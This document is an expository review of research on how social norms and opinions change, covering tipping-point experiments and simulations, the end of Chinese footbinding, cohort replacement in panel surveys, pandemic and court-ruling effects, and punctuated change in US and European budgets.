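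If conditions slowly made a new norm more attractive, loose cultures would adopt it before tight ones, where people conform more. But once a majority holds the new norm, conformity favours it, and the tight culture completes the change faster. Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, found the same pattern in simulations of 1,000 people, a tenth of whom began with the new norm. More conformist populations took longer to reach the critical mass but less time to go from there to full agreement. The same slow change in conditions could therefore produce a shift that looks gradual in a loose country and sudden in a tight one.

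### How large a minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a determined minority can overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Each pair earned money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. Nobody could see what the rest of the group chose, but every group soon settled on a single name.

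The researchers then added confederates who consistently used one new name. In each of five pairs of groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one group and 25 to 31 per cent of the other. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with larger minorities, most ordinary participants had switched, and in those with minorities of 25 to 27 per cent the final share was between 72 and 100 per cent. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent. In one pair, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

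These results fit a model built on Young's, in which people choose the best reply to the interactions they remember. Participants behaved as if they remembered their last 12 or so interactions, and with that memory the model's tipping point for a large population is 24.3 per cent. The tipping point rises with longer memories but stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 interactions. Ten groups are a small sample, and the experiment provides little evidence about minorities between 21 and 25 per cent. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent figure is not universal. Earlier simulations had suggested 10 per cent, and observers of women's roles in organisations had suggested 30 to 40 per cent.

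In a 2025 study with Ashery and Aiello, Andrea Baronchelli, one of Centola's co-authors, ran a similar test on groups of language models instead of people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports that the models formed shared conventions without central direction and that committed minorities could overturn them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) notes that the study also found that biases from the models' training grew stronger as the models interacted. In Young's model, a preference for one convention lowers the number of deviants needed to reach it, so a biased group of models may be easier to tip toward the convention it favors than away from it. It is unclear how far this applies to human groups, since language models often behave inconsistently in social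 simulations.

### Groups that stay with a bad norm

Centola's participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, so no group was stuck with a bad convention. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave participants a reason to want change. Participants chose between Blue and Green and earned points when they matched. At first everyone earned more from Blue, and Blue became the norm. Over time, the researchers made Green worth more than Blue for more and more participants. This is a laboratory version of a smoothly moving optimum, with no shock.

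Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, report that a threshold model put the tipping point at 35 per cent and correctly predicted whether the norm would tip in 23 of 24 experimental societies. A person who switches early is penalized for every mismatch, so a group may stay with Blue long after most of its members would be better off with Green. According to The Living Library's summary of the 2021 version of the study, the wish to avoid losses during the transition often held back beneficial change, and helping groups reach a common understanding of the benefits made change easier.

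A norm is even harder to change if the benefits come late. In *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015) had 195 people, mostly students in Amsterdam, choose in groups of five between a current norm worth 100 points and a new one. In some rounds three members had to choose the new norm for it to take effect, and in others one was enough. They represented a long delay by uncertainty, reasoning that much can go wrong between a decision and its result. They set the chance that the change would happen at 50 or 90 per cent and adjusted the payoffs to match. Some groups could chat for a minute before choosing. The table gives the share of people who chose the new norm the second time they faced each situation.

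| Members needed | Chance that the change happens | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Three of five | 90% | 78.3% | 74.1% |
| One of five | 50% | 53.7% | 0.7% |
| One of five | 90% | 97.1% | 98.1% |

The large effect of uncertainty is less surprising given that the current norm was better at 50 per cent, where members of a group that changed together earned 70 points each. Chat helped groups see this, which is why support for the new norm fell from 53.7 to 0.7 per cent in one condition. The rounds at 90 per cent are better evidence of people getting stuck with an old norm. The new norm paid 110 points in those rounds, but about a quarter of people still kept to the old one when change needed three members.

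A final round tested a real delay. The new norm paid 960 points a week later, and the old one paid 800 at once. The reward for changing together was 20 per cent, twice as large as in the 90 per cent rounds, and its payment was certain. Even so, fewer people chose the new norm than in those rounds. Some may have doubted that they would be paid or able to come back, as Gërxhani and Bruggeman acknowledge. But a week is much shorter than the delays in many real norms, where parents decide for a child and learn the consequences a decade later.

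### Movement, memory and networks

In Centola's groups, anyone could meet anyone, but real people mostly deal with neighbours, colleagues and friends. Shymanski and colleagues placed simulated people on a grid or in a *small-world network*, in which most links are local and a few reach far away. A committed minority never changed its convention, while the rest adopted whichever convention they had seen more often around them. In some runs, the committed members also swapped places with neighbours.

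The minority needed to be roughly 25 per cent of the population when it stayed put, close to Centola's figure, but only about a tenth of that when its members moved even slightly. Across 432 combinations of settings, movement had the strongest effect on the threshold, followed by the length of the run. Longer memory raised the threshold, though each additional step raised it less than the one before. Population size made practically no difference. In a model fitted to the simulations, doubling the minority cut the time to full adoption to roughly a third.

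Given enough time, the new convention took over completely in most settings. This follows partly from the model's assumptions, which give the new convention permanent supporters and the old one none. The result still matters for quoting tipping points, because the minority needed to change a convention within a month may be much larger than the one needed within a century.

The two simulations from 2026 compared different kinds of networks, which would explain why their results seem to disagree. Shymanski and colleagues found almost no difference between grids and small worlds. Lorenzetti and colleagues compared small worlds with *scale-free networks*, in which a few people, called hubs, have a great many contacts, and found that the type of network could determine whether a norm spread at all. In scale-free networks, the result depends on whether a hub adopts the norm early, and no clear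 tipping point appears. Who starts matters less in a grid or a small world, because most people have a similar number of contacts.

Long-distance links can also slow a norm's spread. In Lorenzetti's simulations, when the new norm was only slightly better than the old one, adding these links first sped up its spread and then slowed it. People needed support from several neighbours before they would switch, and too many distant links broke up the local groups that could provide it. When the new norm was much better, one contact was often enough to make someone switch, and additional links mostly helped.

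### Conviction

Andrighetto and Vriens object that studies of tipping points mostly deal with conventions, where approval plays no part. An example is the choice of a name for a picture of a face, which nobody feels guilty about getting wrong. With other norms, people may want approval, or hold moral views that they would not give up even if everyone around them did. Andrighetto and Vriens argue that researchers need to measure these motives to know which ones an intervention should target to bring a group to its tipping point.

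Centola and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They added a bias in favour of the established convention to their model and found that the minority needed to be only slightly larger. But a mild bias shared by everyone is different from a firm conviction held by some. On the street where thresholds run from 0 to 99, suppose the ten households with thresholds from 20 to 29 would never let a lawn die. The first 20 households stop, but none of the others do, so 80 lawns stay green. If the ten households with thresholds from 90 to 99 held the same conviction instead, 90 households would stop. The outcome depends on which thresholds the convinced households have, and a single national percentage does not show that.

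Strong convictions can help change a norm as well as preserve it. Someone has to break the norm while people are still penalised for it, and Andrighetto and Vriens describe such people as having strong personal beliefs and caring less about disapproval. The majority that follows later may change its behaviour without changing its beliefs. The experiments are therefore good evidence that behaviour can tip but weak evidence that values do. After behaviour tips, people may adjust their beliefs to match what they now do, or their values may stay the same.

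Longer experiments could help. Andrighetto and Vriens cite a 30-day online study in which participants reported daily what they did, what they thought was right and what they expected of others. But 30 days is still short compared with how long moral norms last, so history is the better source of evidence about them.

### The end of footbinding

Footbinding in China had moral weight and did great harm. Families wrapped their young daughters' feet tightly to keep them small, which was painful and permanent. Broadstreet explains that people associated bound feet with beauty and high status, and that a girl needed them to marry well. The practice had been widespread since the eleventh century, but it began to lose popularity in the 1870s and was gone less than a hundred years later.

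The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families who practiced footbinding had been caught in a bad equilibrium. Even parents who hated the practice had reason to continue it, because a daughter with natural feet might never find a husband if other families still insisted on bound feet. The decision was harder because parents had to make it in her childhood, years before they would learn whether she could marry. Families could escape this equilibrium only if a large enough group gave up footbinding together.

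The first families to give up footbinding came from the educated, Western-oriented elite, and they coordinated through anti-footbinding societies. A family that joined could leave its daughters' feet unbound and still expect them to marry, because other members had sons. In the threshold model, this reduced the number of families that had to act first. Enough families to form a small marriage market could now start the change, where before it had required most of a region. The societies also spread information about the harm of footbinding and the advantages of natural feet.

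Outside pressure also contributed. The decline followed China's defeats by Western powers in the Opium Wars, which ended in 1842 and 1860, and the resulting loss of status. But the practice survived the first defeat by about thirty years and the second by at least ten. That delay is more consistent with a norm that weakened under pressure and then gave way than with one removed by a single shock. The timing alone is not conclusive, because Western influence was also growing throughout the period.

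Footbinding also shows that counting visible behaviour can mislead. Bound feet do not recover, so even if every family in a village had stopped binding on the same day, the share of women with bound feet would have fallen only over a lifetime, as older women died and unbound girls replaced them. To find out how suddenly the norm changed, a historian has to sort the women by year of birth.

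## Opinion surveys across generations and after sudden events

Survey researchers sort people by year of birth for the same reason a historian of footbinding does. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that in 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Many adults may have changed their minds, or the law's supporters may have died and been replaced by younger people who had never agreed with them. Sociologists call this second kind of change *cohort replacement*, a cohort being the people born in a given period.

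### Deaths and changes of mind

A survey can follow a cohort even if it draws a new sample each time. People born in 1955 were 35 in 1990 and 55 in 2010. If their average answer was the same in both years, any changes of mind among them must have cancelled out.

Suppose the town with the reservoir has three equal-sized generations of adults, and a pollster asks them whether it is acceptable to let a lawn go brown. A second survey takes place twenty years later, after the oldest generation has died and a new one has grown up. The table shows the share who say yes in each survey, in three versions of the town.

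| | Nobody changes their mind | Some people do | Only the year matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest generation | 30%, then gone | 40%, then gone | 50%, then gone |
| Middle generation | 50% → 50% | 50% → 60% | 50% → 70% |
| Youngest generation | 70% → 70% | 60% → 70% | 50% → 70% |
| New generation | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Whole town | 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% |
| Points added by changes of mind | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
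| Points added by replacement | 20 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

In the middle version, the surviving generations make up two-thirds of the second survey, so their rise of 10 points adds 6.7 points to the town's average. The new generation makes up the remaining third and is 40 points more favourable than the one it replaced, which adds 13.3 points.

In the last version, year of birth has no effect on anyone's views, yet a third of the change still counts as replacement because the newcomers hold the current opinion and the people who died held the old one. The split between the two sources therefore counts the change without identifying its cause. The newcomers may have learned their views from the same events that changed their parents' minds.

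Cohort replacement changes average opinion slowly. If adult life lasts about sixty years, roughly one adult in sixty is replaced each year, so even a gap of 50 points between the newcomers and the dying moves the average by only 0.8 points a year. Unlike a random walk, replacement also has momentum. In the town where nobody changes their mind, support would climb from 70 to 83 per cent over the following twenty years even if the next generation were no more favourable than the last. A forecaster can therefore predict much of the trend by comparing the young with the old.

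A gradual trend can begin with a sudden change. If an event permanently changed the outlook of everyone who grew up after it but left older people's outlook as it was, the national average would move in nearly a straight line for about sixty years.

### How much adults change

Following individuals takes a panel survey. The GSS ran three overlapping panels between 2006 and 2014, whose members each gave three interviews over four years. Kiley and Vaisey used 183 questions and scales from these panels, on subjects from abortion and race to churchgoing, to compare two accounts of how a person answers:

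active updating: y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Here y(t) is the person's answer at time t and v(t) is any new influence at that time. Under *active updating*, the new influence becomes part of the person's starting point for the next interview. Under *settled dispositions*, each person returns to a fixed tendency U, formed in youth. Palaeontologists fit the same two models to fossils and call them random walk and stasis.

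The test is how well the first two answers predict the third:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If dispositions are settled, the first answer is as informative as the second, and φ is 0.5. If people update and report their views without error, the first answer adds nothing useful to the second, and φ is 1.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 items, about 40 per cent, and most values of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If dispositions were settled, about half of these people, or 129, should have repeated their second answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people,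 less than 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

That surplus is probably only half the number of lasting switchers, since the expected 129 would include some of them. If everyone who truly switched kept the new answer and the others split evenly, there were 37 lasting switchers, or 1.6 per cent of the sample. Both estimates are small. By Kiley and Vaisey's own count, fewer than 1 per cent of people changed lastingly on most items, and no more than 5 per cent did on any item.

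Their method cannot detect an event that moves everyone's answer by the same amount, because the constant α would absorb the shift and leave φ unchanged. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted models to all three answers and to the averages, treating each item in each panel as one of 536 separate cases. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and the active updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest too close to call. A still simpler model, with no updating and no movement in the average, fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably, so uniform shifts were uncommon too.

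Only three items favoured updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, going to bars, and having a gun at home. These are habits and possessions, and Vaisey and Kiley point out that a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

Slow drift is hard to see in four years, however. Suppose everyone's true view follows process A, the random walk with a yearly variance of 0.02. Let the variance between people start at 1, and let random error add 0.5 to the variance of each answer. Then φ is 0.53, which would be hard to distinguish from 0.5 with a sample of two or three thousand people. Yet over fifty years this drift would double the variance between people. Process B, with its rare jumps, would give exactly the same φ, because φ depends only on variances and covariances. The panels are therefore good evidence that few adults change much in four years, but weak evidence about whether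 the change that does occur comes in small steps or rare jumps.

Small rates of change also add up. If every adult had a 1 per cent chance of lasting change in each two-year period, 26 per cent would change at least once in sixty years. For this reason, Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels and allowed for both an early imprint and later adaptation. Adults did change, but by little compared with the lasting differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces much of the dispute to a habit of testing the models against each other, which shows whether people change but not how much.

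### When adults do update

The GSS panels contain some exceptions. Young adults updated more than their elders on 14 of the 22 items that showed a clear age difference. Answers about whether most people can be trusted, and about whether respondents call themselves liberal or conservative, stopped showing any sign of updating after age 30.

Kiley and Vaisey found updating at all ages on all six items about gay rights. During those years President Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage, and some Republican leaders followed. Opinion on legalising marijuana was also shifting fast, but they found much weaker updating on that issue and attribute most of the change to cohort replacement.

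Confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. It was 0.95 in the panel where the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the panel interviewed entirely during Obama's presidency. People may well have been judging a different president by the same values.

Vaisey and Kiley conclude that the circumstances that durably change adults' attitudes are rare and seem confined to major public events. For an individual, this pattern is closer to long stability with occasional jumps than to steady drift. Pasin, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term*, instead liken settled dispositions to gradualism and active updating to punctuated equilibrium. Their comparison works for national averages, because a population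 with settled dispositions changes only as people die and younger generations replace them. It doesn't work for individuals, because a settled person's attitudes stay the same, while those of someone who is updating may change in small steps.

### Topics people avoid

The American panels cover one country for eight years. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, looked at 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. Their data come from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to new national samples every few years. For each question they calculated

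τ = variance explained by year of birth alone / variance explained by year of birth and year of survey together

The denominator allows each cohort's average to change linearly over time. A τ near 1 means that knowing when people answered adds nothing to knowing when they were born.

Most opinions barely moved in four decades. The most consistent large change was growing acceptance of homosexuality, with a τ of about 0.67 in the United States. But τ can overstate replacement's share of a change when both processes are at work. In the three versions of the town, τ would be 1, 0.9 and 0.33, while replacement supplies 100, 67 and 33 per cent of the change. The American figure therefore does not mean that replacement produced two-thirds of the change.

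To measure how sensitive each topic is, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked 802 people online how hard most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked among the most sensitive topics in most countries. Changes in opinion on sensitive topics followed cohort lines more closely, though these opinions had not clearly changed more or less than others overall. A topic one standard deviation more sensitive had a predicted τ about 0.15 higher in both Mexico and Sweden. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey call the effect modest and suggest that it may arise because such opinions are central to how people see the world, and because people who never discuss a subject seldom learn that others have changed their minds.

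National events broke the pattern in some countries. In Argentina, confidence in the courts shifted within cohorts around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship. In Japan, confidence in the armed forces shifted within cohorts while they were being restructured. Both cases resemble the American presidency item, since the institution changed as well as the public. The method fits a straight line, which cannot show a rise followed by a fall, so it would also miss any event whose effect wore off.

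### Faster than the generations

Acceptance of homosexuality has changed too quickly for generational replacement alone to explain. Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart (2017), in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, propose an explanation for both slow and fast change. People who grow up with economic and physical security tend to put less weight on material needs and to welcome social change. Because people form these values in youth, a society's values trail its living conditions by decades.

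Norms about gender and sexuality changed slowly at first and then faster. What Inglehart and colleagues call *pro-fertility norms* uphold traditional gender roles and stigmatise sex that cannot lead to children, while *individual-choice norms* accept gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality. They argue that the shift towards individual-choice norms passed a tipping point in rich countries, after which pressure to conform, which had slowed the change, began to speed it up.

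Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts American support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage at 27 per cent in 1996 and 71 per cent in 2022, a rise of 44 points in 26 years. If one adult in sixty is replaced each year, about 43 per cent of the adult population would have been replaced in that time. Replacement alone could have added at most 43 points, and only if every adult who died had been opposed and every newcomer in favour. With a more believable gap of 50 points in support between the two groups, it would have added about 22. A large part of the rise must therefore have come from adults who changed their minds, which agrees with the updating in the GSS panels.

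The speed of the change does not prove there was a tipping point. Party leaders changed their public positions in the same years, and steady persuasion could also shift opinion faster than generational replacement alone.

### The shape of the marriage curve, and its reversal

A driftless random walk is a poor description of the 44-point rise over 26 years. If opinion took independent yearly steps with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would typically end up about 10 points from its start, and the actual change was more than four times that. Researchers pick out this series because it moved so far, but a change this large would be surprising even as the largest among several hundred questions that all followed such random walks.

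Choosing between a straight-line trend and an S-curve is harder. Andrighetto and Vriens describe norm change as S-shaped, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. But if a straight line and a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, are both drawn through 27 per cent in 1996 and 71 per cent in 2022, they never differ by more than one percentage point between those years. That is less than the sampling error of a poll of about 1,000 people, which is about 3 points either way. The two shapes differ noticeably only near 0 and 100 per cent, and the straight line would eventually pass 100 per cent.

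The straight line predicts 78 per cent support in 2026 and the logistic curve 77, but Gallup found 65. Support had held at 71 per cent in 2023, then fell to 69 in 2024 and a little further each year after that. FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) gives the latest sample as 1,001 adults, interviewed by telephone. With a sample of that size, no single year's decline since 2023 can be distinguished from sampling noise, but a fall of six points from two successive readings of 71 probably can. An S-curve with a ceiling near 70 per cent could explain a plateau but not this decline.

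Replacement cannot explain the fall either. Only about 7 per cent of adults would have been replaced between 2022 and 2026, so the newcomers would have had to be almost 90 points less favourable than the people who died. Adults changed their minds again, this time in the other direction, and most of the change was among Republicans. Their support dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent, while support fell six points to 67 per cent among independents and stayed at 87 per cent among Democrats. Part of the Republican drop may reflect people joining or leaving the party, since party affiliation was one of the items on which Kiley and Vaisey found the most updating.

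Gallup links the decline to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. The timing fits, as it did a decade earlier when leaders of both parties moved in the opposite direction. If Republicans and Democrats each look mainly to their own side for approval, a model with a single national tipping point is also wrong, because a norm can weaken in one party while staying secure in the other.

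Answers to a related question in the same Gallup survey followed a different pattern. The share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, fell to 64 per cent in 2023, and has stayed near that level since, at 62 per cent in 2026. Support for same-sex marriage did not change in the year of that drop. An analyst with only the moral question might report a *change point*, an abrupt switch in the process that produces the observations, while one with only the marriage question might report a slow decline. Some of the drop could be noise from an unusually high reading in 2022, but the contrast is still a reason not to judge how a society's values are changing from any one question.

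### The first months of the pandemic

COVID-19 was about as large and sudden a shock as survey researchers are likely to meet. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024) happened to have surveyed people about norms between April and December 2019, and they repeated the survey between March and July 2020. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports the answers of 30,431 people in 43 countries across the two rounds.

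The researchers expected norms to tighten across the board, and they registered this prediction before looking at the second round of data. According to an influential theory, societies under threat rely on strict rules to coordinate, and a general habit of obeying rules helps even when some of the rules are unrelated to the threat.

The perceived strength of social norms fell slightly between 2019 and 2020, by about 0.11 standard deviations. The change was not statistically significant in 35 of the 43 countries, and only one country showed a significant rise. People also reported punishing rule-breakers a little less often. Disapproval of behavior like listening to music on headphones at a funeral showed no consistent change. But when shown six occasions on which people might wash their hands, respondents picked an average of 4.07 in 2019 and 4.50 in 2020, a rise of 0.32 standard deviations.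 The average rose in 41 of the 42 countries with usable data, and it rose more where people were more afraid of COVID-19. The strictness of government measures made no detectable difference.

Pasin and colleagues used the same two rounds to study broader values, so their results are not independent evidence. They found no change in collectivism, the value placed on duty, traditionalism, or acceptance of homosexuality, divorce, abortion and suicide. Objections to spitting in various places grew, and the share of respondents who saw disease as a real threat to their society rose from 54 to 70 per cent. The first three null results deserve some caution because they come from comparing country averages, and 43 countries are enough to detect only fairly large effects.

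Pasin and colleagues also note that many studies reporting cultural change from the pandemic had no data from before it. Studies with measurements from before and after the outbreak began had much more mixed results. Without earlier data, a researcher who finds strong norms during a crisis can easily attribute them to the crisis even if they were already strong.

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, shocks move the optimum in every common dimension, but during the pandemic the values people held moved only in a few dimensions closely tied to the disease. Either the optimum had moved only in those dimensions, or it had moved in more of them and people had yet to catch up. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a survey of the values people hold. Andrighetto and colleagues think it quite possible that people adjust slowly, and note that countries' tightness scores in 2019 still correlated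 at 0.89 with scores from 2000 to 2003.

Three-quarters of the respondents were students and the average age was 25, so the results may not hold for older people, who faced the greatest danger. But if values become more stable with age, students should have been the most likely to change, and their broader values hardly moved.

### A court ruling and what people think others think

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, followed 1,063 people through five surveys before and after the decision, asking about their own views and how much they thought other Americans supported same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people's estimates of others' support rose, but their own attitudes did not reliably change. According to the Behavioral Scientist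 essay *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, this was true of both liberals and conservatives.

Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had run an experiment in which participants read a made-up expert opinion that a decision in favour was either very likely or very unlikely. In the experiment, both perceived support and personal attitudes were more favourable among those who expected a ruling in favour. The study of the real event is better evidence of what the ruling did, since participants in an experiment answer moments after reading a single message. In the Association for Psychological Science's account of the research, *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard explains that other commitments, such as religious belief, hold personal opinions in place.

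Perceived norms can change suddenly while people's values stay the same. Where people have been hiding their real preferences, that change can be enough to cause a sudden shift in behaviour.

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had protected abortion rights. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues interviewed a panel before a draft of the decision leaked, after the leak, and after the official release. They again found no direct effect on personal opinions about abortion. But participants came to believe that the public supported abortion more than they had thought, even though the Court had ruled against abortion rights. Clark and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of opposition to the ruling was responsible.

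Attitudes may follow over a longer period. Eric Hehman and colleagues compared American states that legalised same-sex marriage at different times, in work described by McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* In states that passed their own legislation, anti-gay bias was already falling and then fell about twice as fast. There was a backlash in the 15 states that had not acted before the Supreme Court imposed the change. States may legislate just when opinion is about to change faster anyway, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than interviews with the same people before and after a fixed date. However, it covers years, while Tankard and Paluck's study covered five months.

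### What never reaches the questionnaire

Pollsters tend to start asking about an issue when it becomes contested and to stop once nearly everyone agrees. Gallup's series on same-sex marriage begins in 1996, when 27 per cent approved, and its question on the morality of changing one's gender begins in 2021. The GSS dropped its question on banning interracial marriage when hardly anyone still supported a ban. If norms stay stable for long periods between short periods of change, surveys will mainly record the change and miss the stability before and after it, so a punctuated pattern would look like a trend in the survey record.

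The existing series are short. Each GSS panel has three interviews, and the World Values Survey has covered a typical country only a handful of times in four decades, too few for the model-fitting that palaeontologists use. National averages can also hide jumps that individuals make at different times. Splitting the sample can change the apparent pattern, as when a six-point national decline turns out to be an 18-point drop in one party and none in the other.

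People may also hide their opinions from interviewers. Someone who conceals an unpopular opinion in the same way at every interview will appear to have stable views, even after privately changing their mind. This could explain part of the finding on sensitive topics, where older people may have changed their views without admitting it. Tankard and Paluck's results offer some reassurance, because if participants had been adjusting their answers to match the perceived majority view, their reported attitudes should have risen along with their estimates of public support, and they did not.

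## Laws, budgets and political institutions

Governments leave longer and more regular records than pollsters do. Researchers can follow yearly US federal spending back to 1800, which allows statistical tests that would not work on a question asked in only ten surveys. But spending records show what a government did, and it may have acted decades before or after people wanted it to.

### Attention and friction

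In their 1993 theory of policy change, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the same process to explain both long periods of little change and sudden reform. Politicians can deal seriously with only a few issues at a time, and Baumgartner and Epp (2013) argue in *Explaining Punctuations* that they pay too much attention to those few and too little to the rest. Rules add *institutional friction*, the effort needed to turn a demand into a decision. An American bill needs a hearing, a majority in each chamber of Congress and normally the president's signature. A small mismatch between policy and circumstances is seldom worth that effort, so it grows until somebody forces a large correction.

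Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, give the example of Social Security, the US public pension programme. Congress amended it substantially in 1939, and calls for further expansion began almost at once. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged expansion, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone. Yet for a decade Congress passed only two small changes, one for certain merchant seamen and one for the survivors of veterans killed in the war. The 1950 reform then raised old-age benefits by 77 per cent and covered many more people. Real spending, which had grown by 3 per cent in the previous fiscal year, grew by 25 per cent in the next and 37 per cent in the year after that.

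A threshold of this kind can turn smooth drift in values into jumps in the law. Suppose the town's values follow process A, the random walk with a yearly variance of 0.02. The council keeps its water law until it is at least one unit away from those values, then passes a new law that matches them. On average, the law changes about every 59 years, by about 1.1 units, and its yearly changes have a kurtosis of about 60. The law looks much like process B even though the values never jump. If the council acts at a gap of half a unit, the law changes about every 17 years and the kurtosis falls to about 18.

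Unlike in process B, the chance that this law is reformed depends on how long ago it was last reformed. A second reform within a year is practically impossible, and the chance rises as more time passes.

Friction can also create shocks for people who live under the law. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, institutions pull the optimum towards the population's average values at a constant rate. If institutions instead waited until the gap between the two was large, the optimum could jump without an outside shock.

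### From elections to budgets

If friction causes the jumps, the distribution of changes should have heavier tails when decisions have to clear more obstacles. Jones and colleagues tested this on 15 American datasets totaling 305,486 observations. The table gives the kurtosis of the main series; a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

| What changes | Interval | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the House of Representatives, by district | 2 years | 3.7 |
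| Votes for the Senate, by seat | 6 years | 4.5 |
| Votes for president, by county | 4 years | 5.9 |
| Dow Jones share index | 1 day | 7.6 |
| *New York Times* stories, by topic | 1 year | 10.2 |
| Executive orders, by topic | 1 year | 9.8 |
| Statutes, by topic | 1 year | 23.8 |
| Senate hearings, by topic | 1 year | 28.4 |
| House hearings, by topic | 1 year | 29.3 |
| Total federal spending, 1800–1994 | 1 year | 59.6 |
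| Spending that Congress authorises, by programme | 1 year | 85.3 |

Jones and colleagues treat elections, markets and news as inputs. Average kurtosis is 6.4 for these inputs, 22.8 for the policy process (including hearings, executive orders and statutes) and 72.4 for budgets. Because the inputs are less heavy-tailed than the budgets, it seems more likely that something in the process of government adds the extremes than that governments simply pass on the jumps they receive.

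Kurtosis depends on the interval between measurements, which differs across these series. If changes were independent, the share index would have a yearly kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and presidential votes would have one of about 14 if the opinions behind them moved in yearly steps. Both figures are far below those for budgets. News is a less reliable input, since reporters often respond to what politicians are already doing, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

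The order within the policy process fits the theory less well. Passing a statute is much harder than holding a hearing, yet statutes have the lower kurtosis. Executive orders, which also require a president to settle disputes between agencies, are no more heavy-tailed than newspaper coverage. Part of the problem may be that the series for statutes records how many laws Congress passed on each topic, about 18 a year on average, so the 1950 Social Security reform counts as much as a technical amendment.

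Jones and colleagues also fitted curves to the distributions, because a few extreme values can dominate kurtosis. A double exponential, in which the frequency of changes falls off exponentially on both sides of a central peak, fitted best for everything except budgets. For increases, the slopes followed the predicted order, steepest for news, then hearings, executive orders and statutes. But making an exponential curve shallower only stretches it, and a symmetrical one has a kurtosis of 6 whatever its slope. The shallow slope for statutes therefore shows that they vary widely from year to year, not that they alternate between calm and upheaval. The contrast between elections and budgets is stronger evidence for friction than the order of the slopes.

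The pattern also appears outside the United States. Baumgartner et al. (2009) compared the United States with Belgium and Denmark and found that, in each country, kurtosis was higher for decisions that were harder to make.

### Budgets in thirty countries

In Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, researchers extended the budget test to several Western democracies and concluded that yearly changes follow a power law, under which very large changes are rare but far more common than on a normal curve. To compare countries, they and later researchers have used *L-kurtosis*, which depends less on a handful of extremes. To see how it works, take four yearly changes at random and put them in order. Repeating this many times gives the averages in the formula:

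L-kurtosis = average of (largest − smallest − 3 × gap between the middle two) / (2 × average gap between two random changes)

L-kurtosis is high when most changes are nearly alike and a few are huge, because the middle two are then usually close together while the largest and smallest are sometimes far apart. It cannot exceed 1. It is about 0.12 for any normal curve, including process A, and 0.95 for process B. Workman and Thomas (2024) note that the measure works well in small samples, but that scholars disagree about whether it captures punctuation in the theory's sense.

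Cavalieri (2025), in *The shape of the budget. European countries' public expenditure through crises*, applied this measure to thirty European countries between 1995 and 2022. Across ten broad categories of spending, such as health and defence, every country had a higher value than a normal curve would give. France had the lowest, 0.21, and Estonia the highest, 0.83. Half of all yearly changes lay between a cut of 1.8 per cent and a rise of 6.5 per cent, but one in twenty was a rise of more than 22 per cent.

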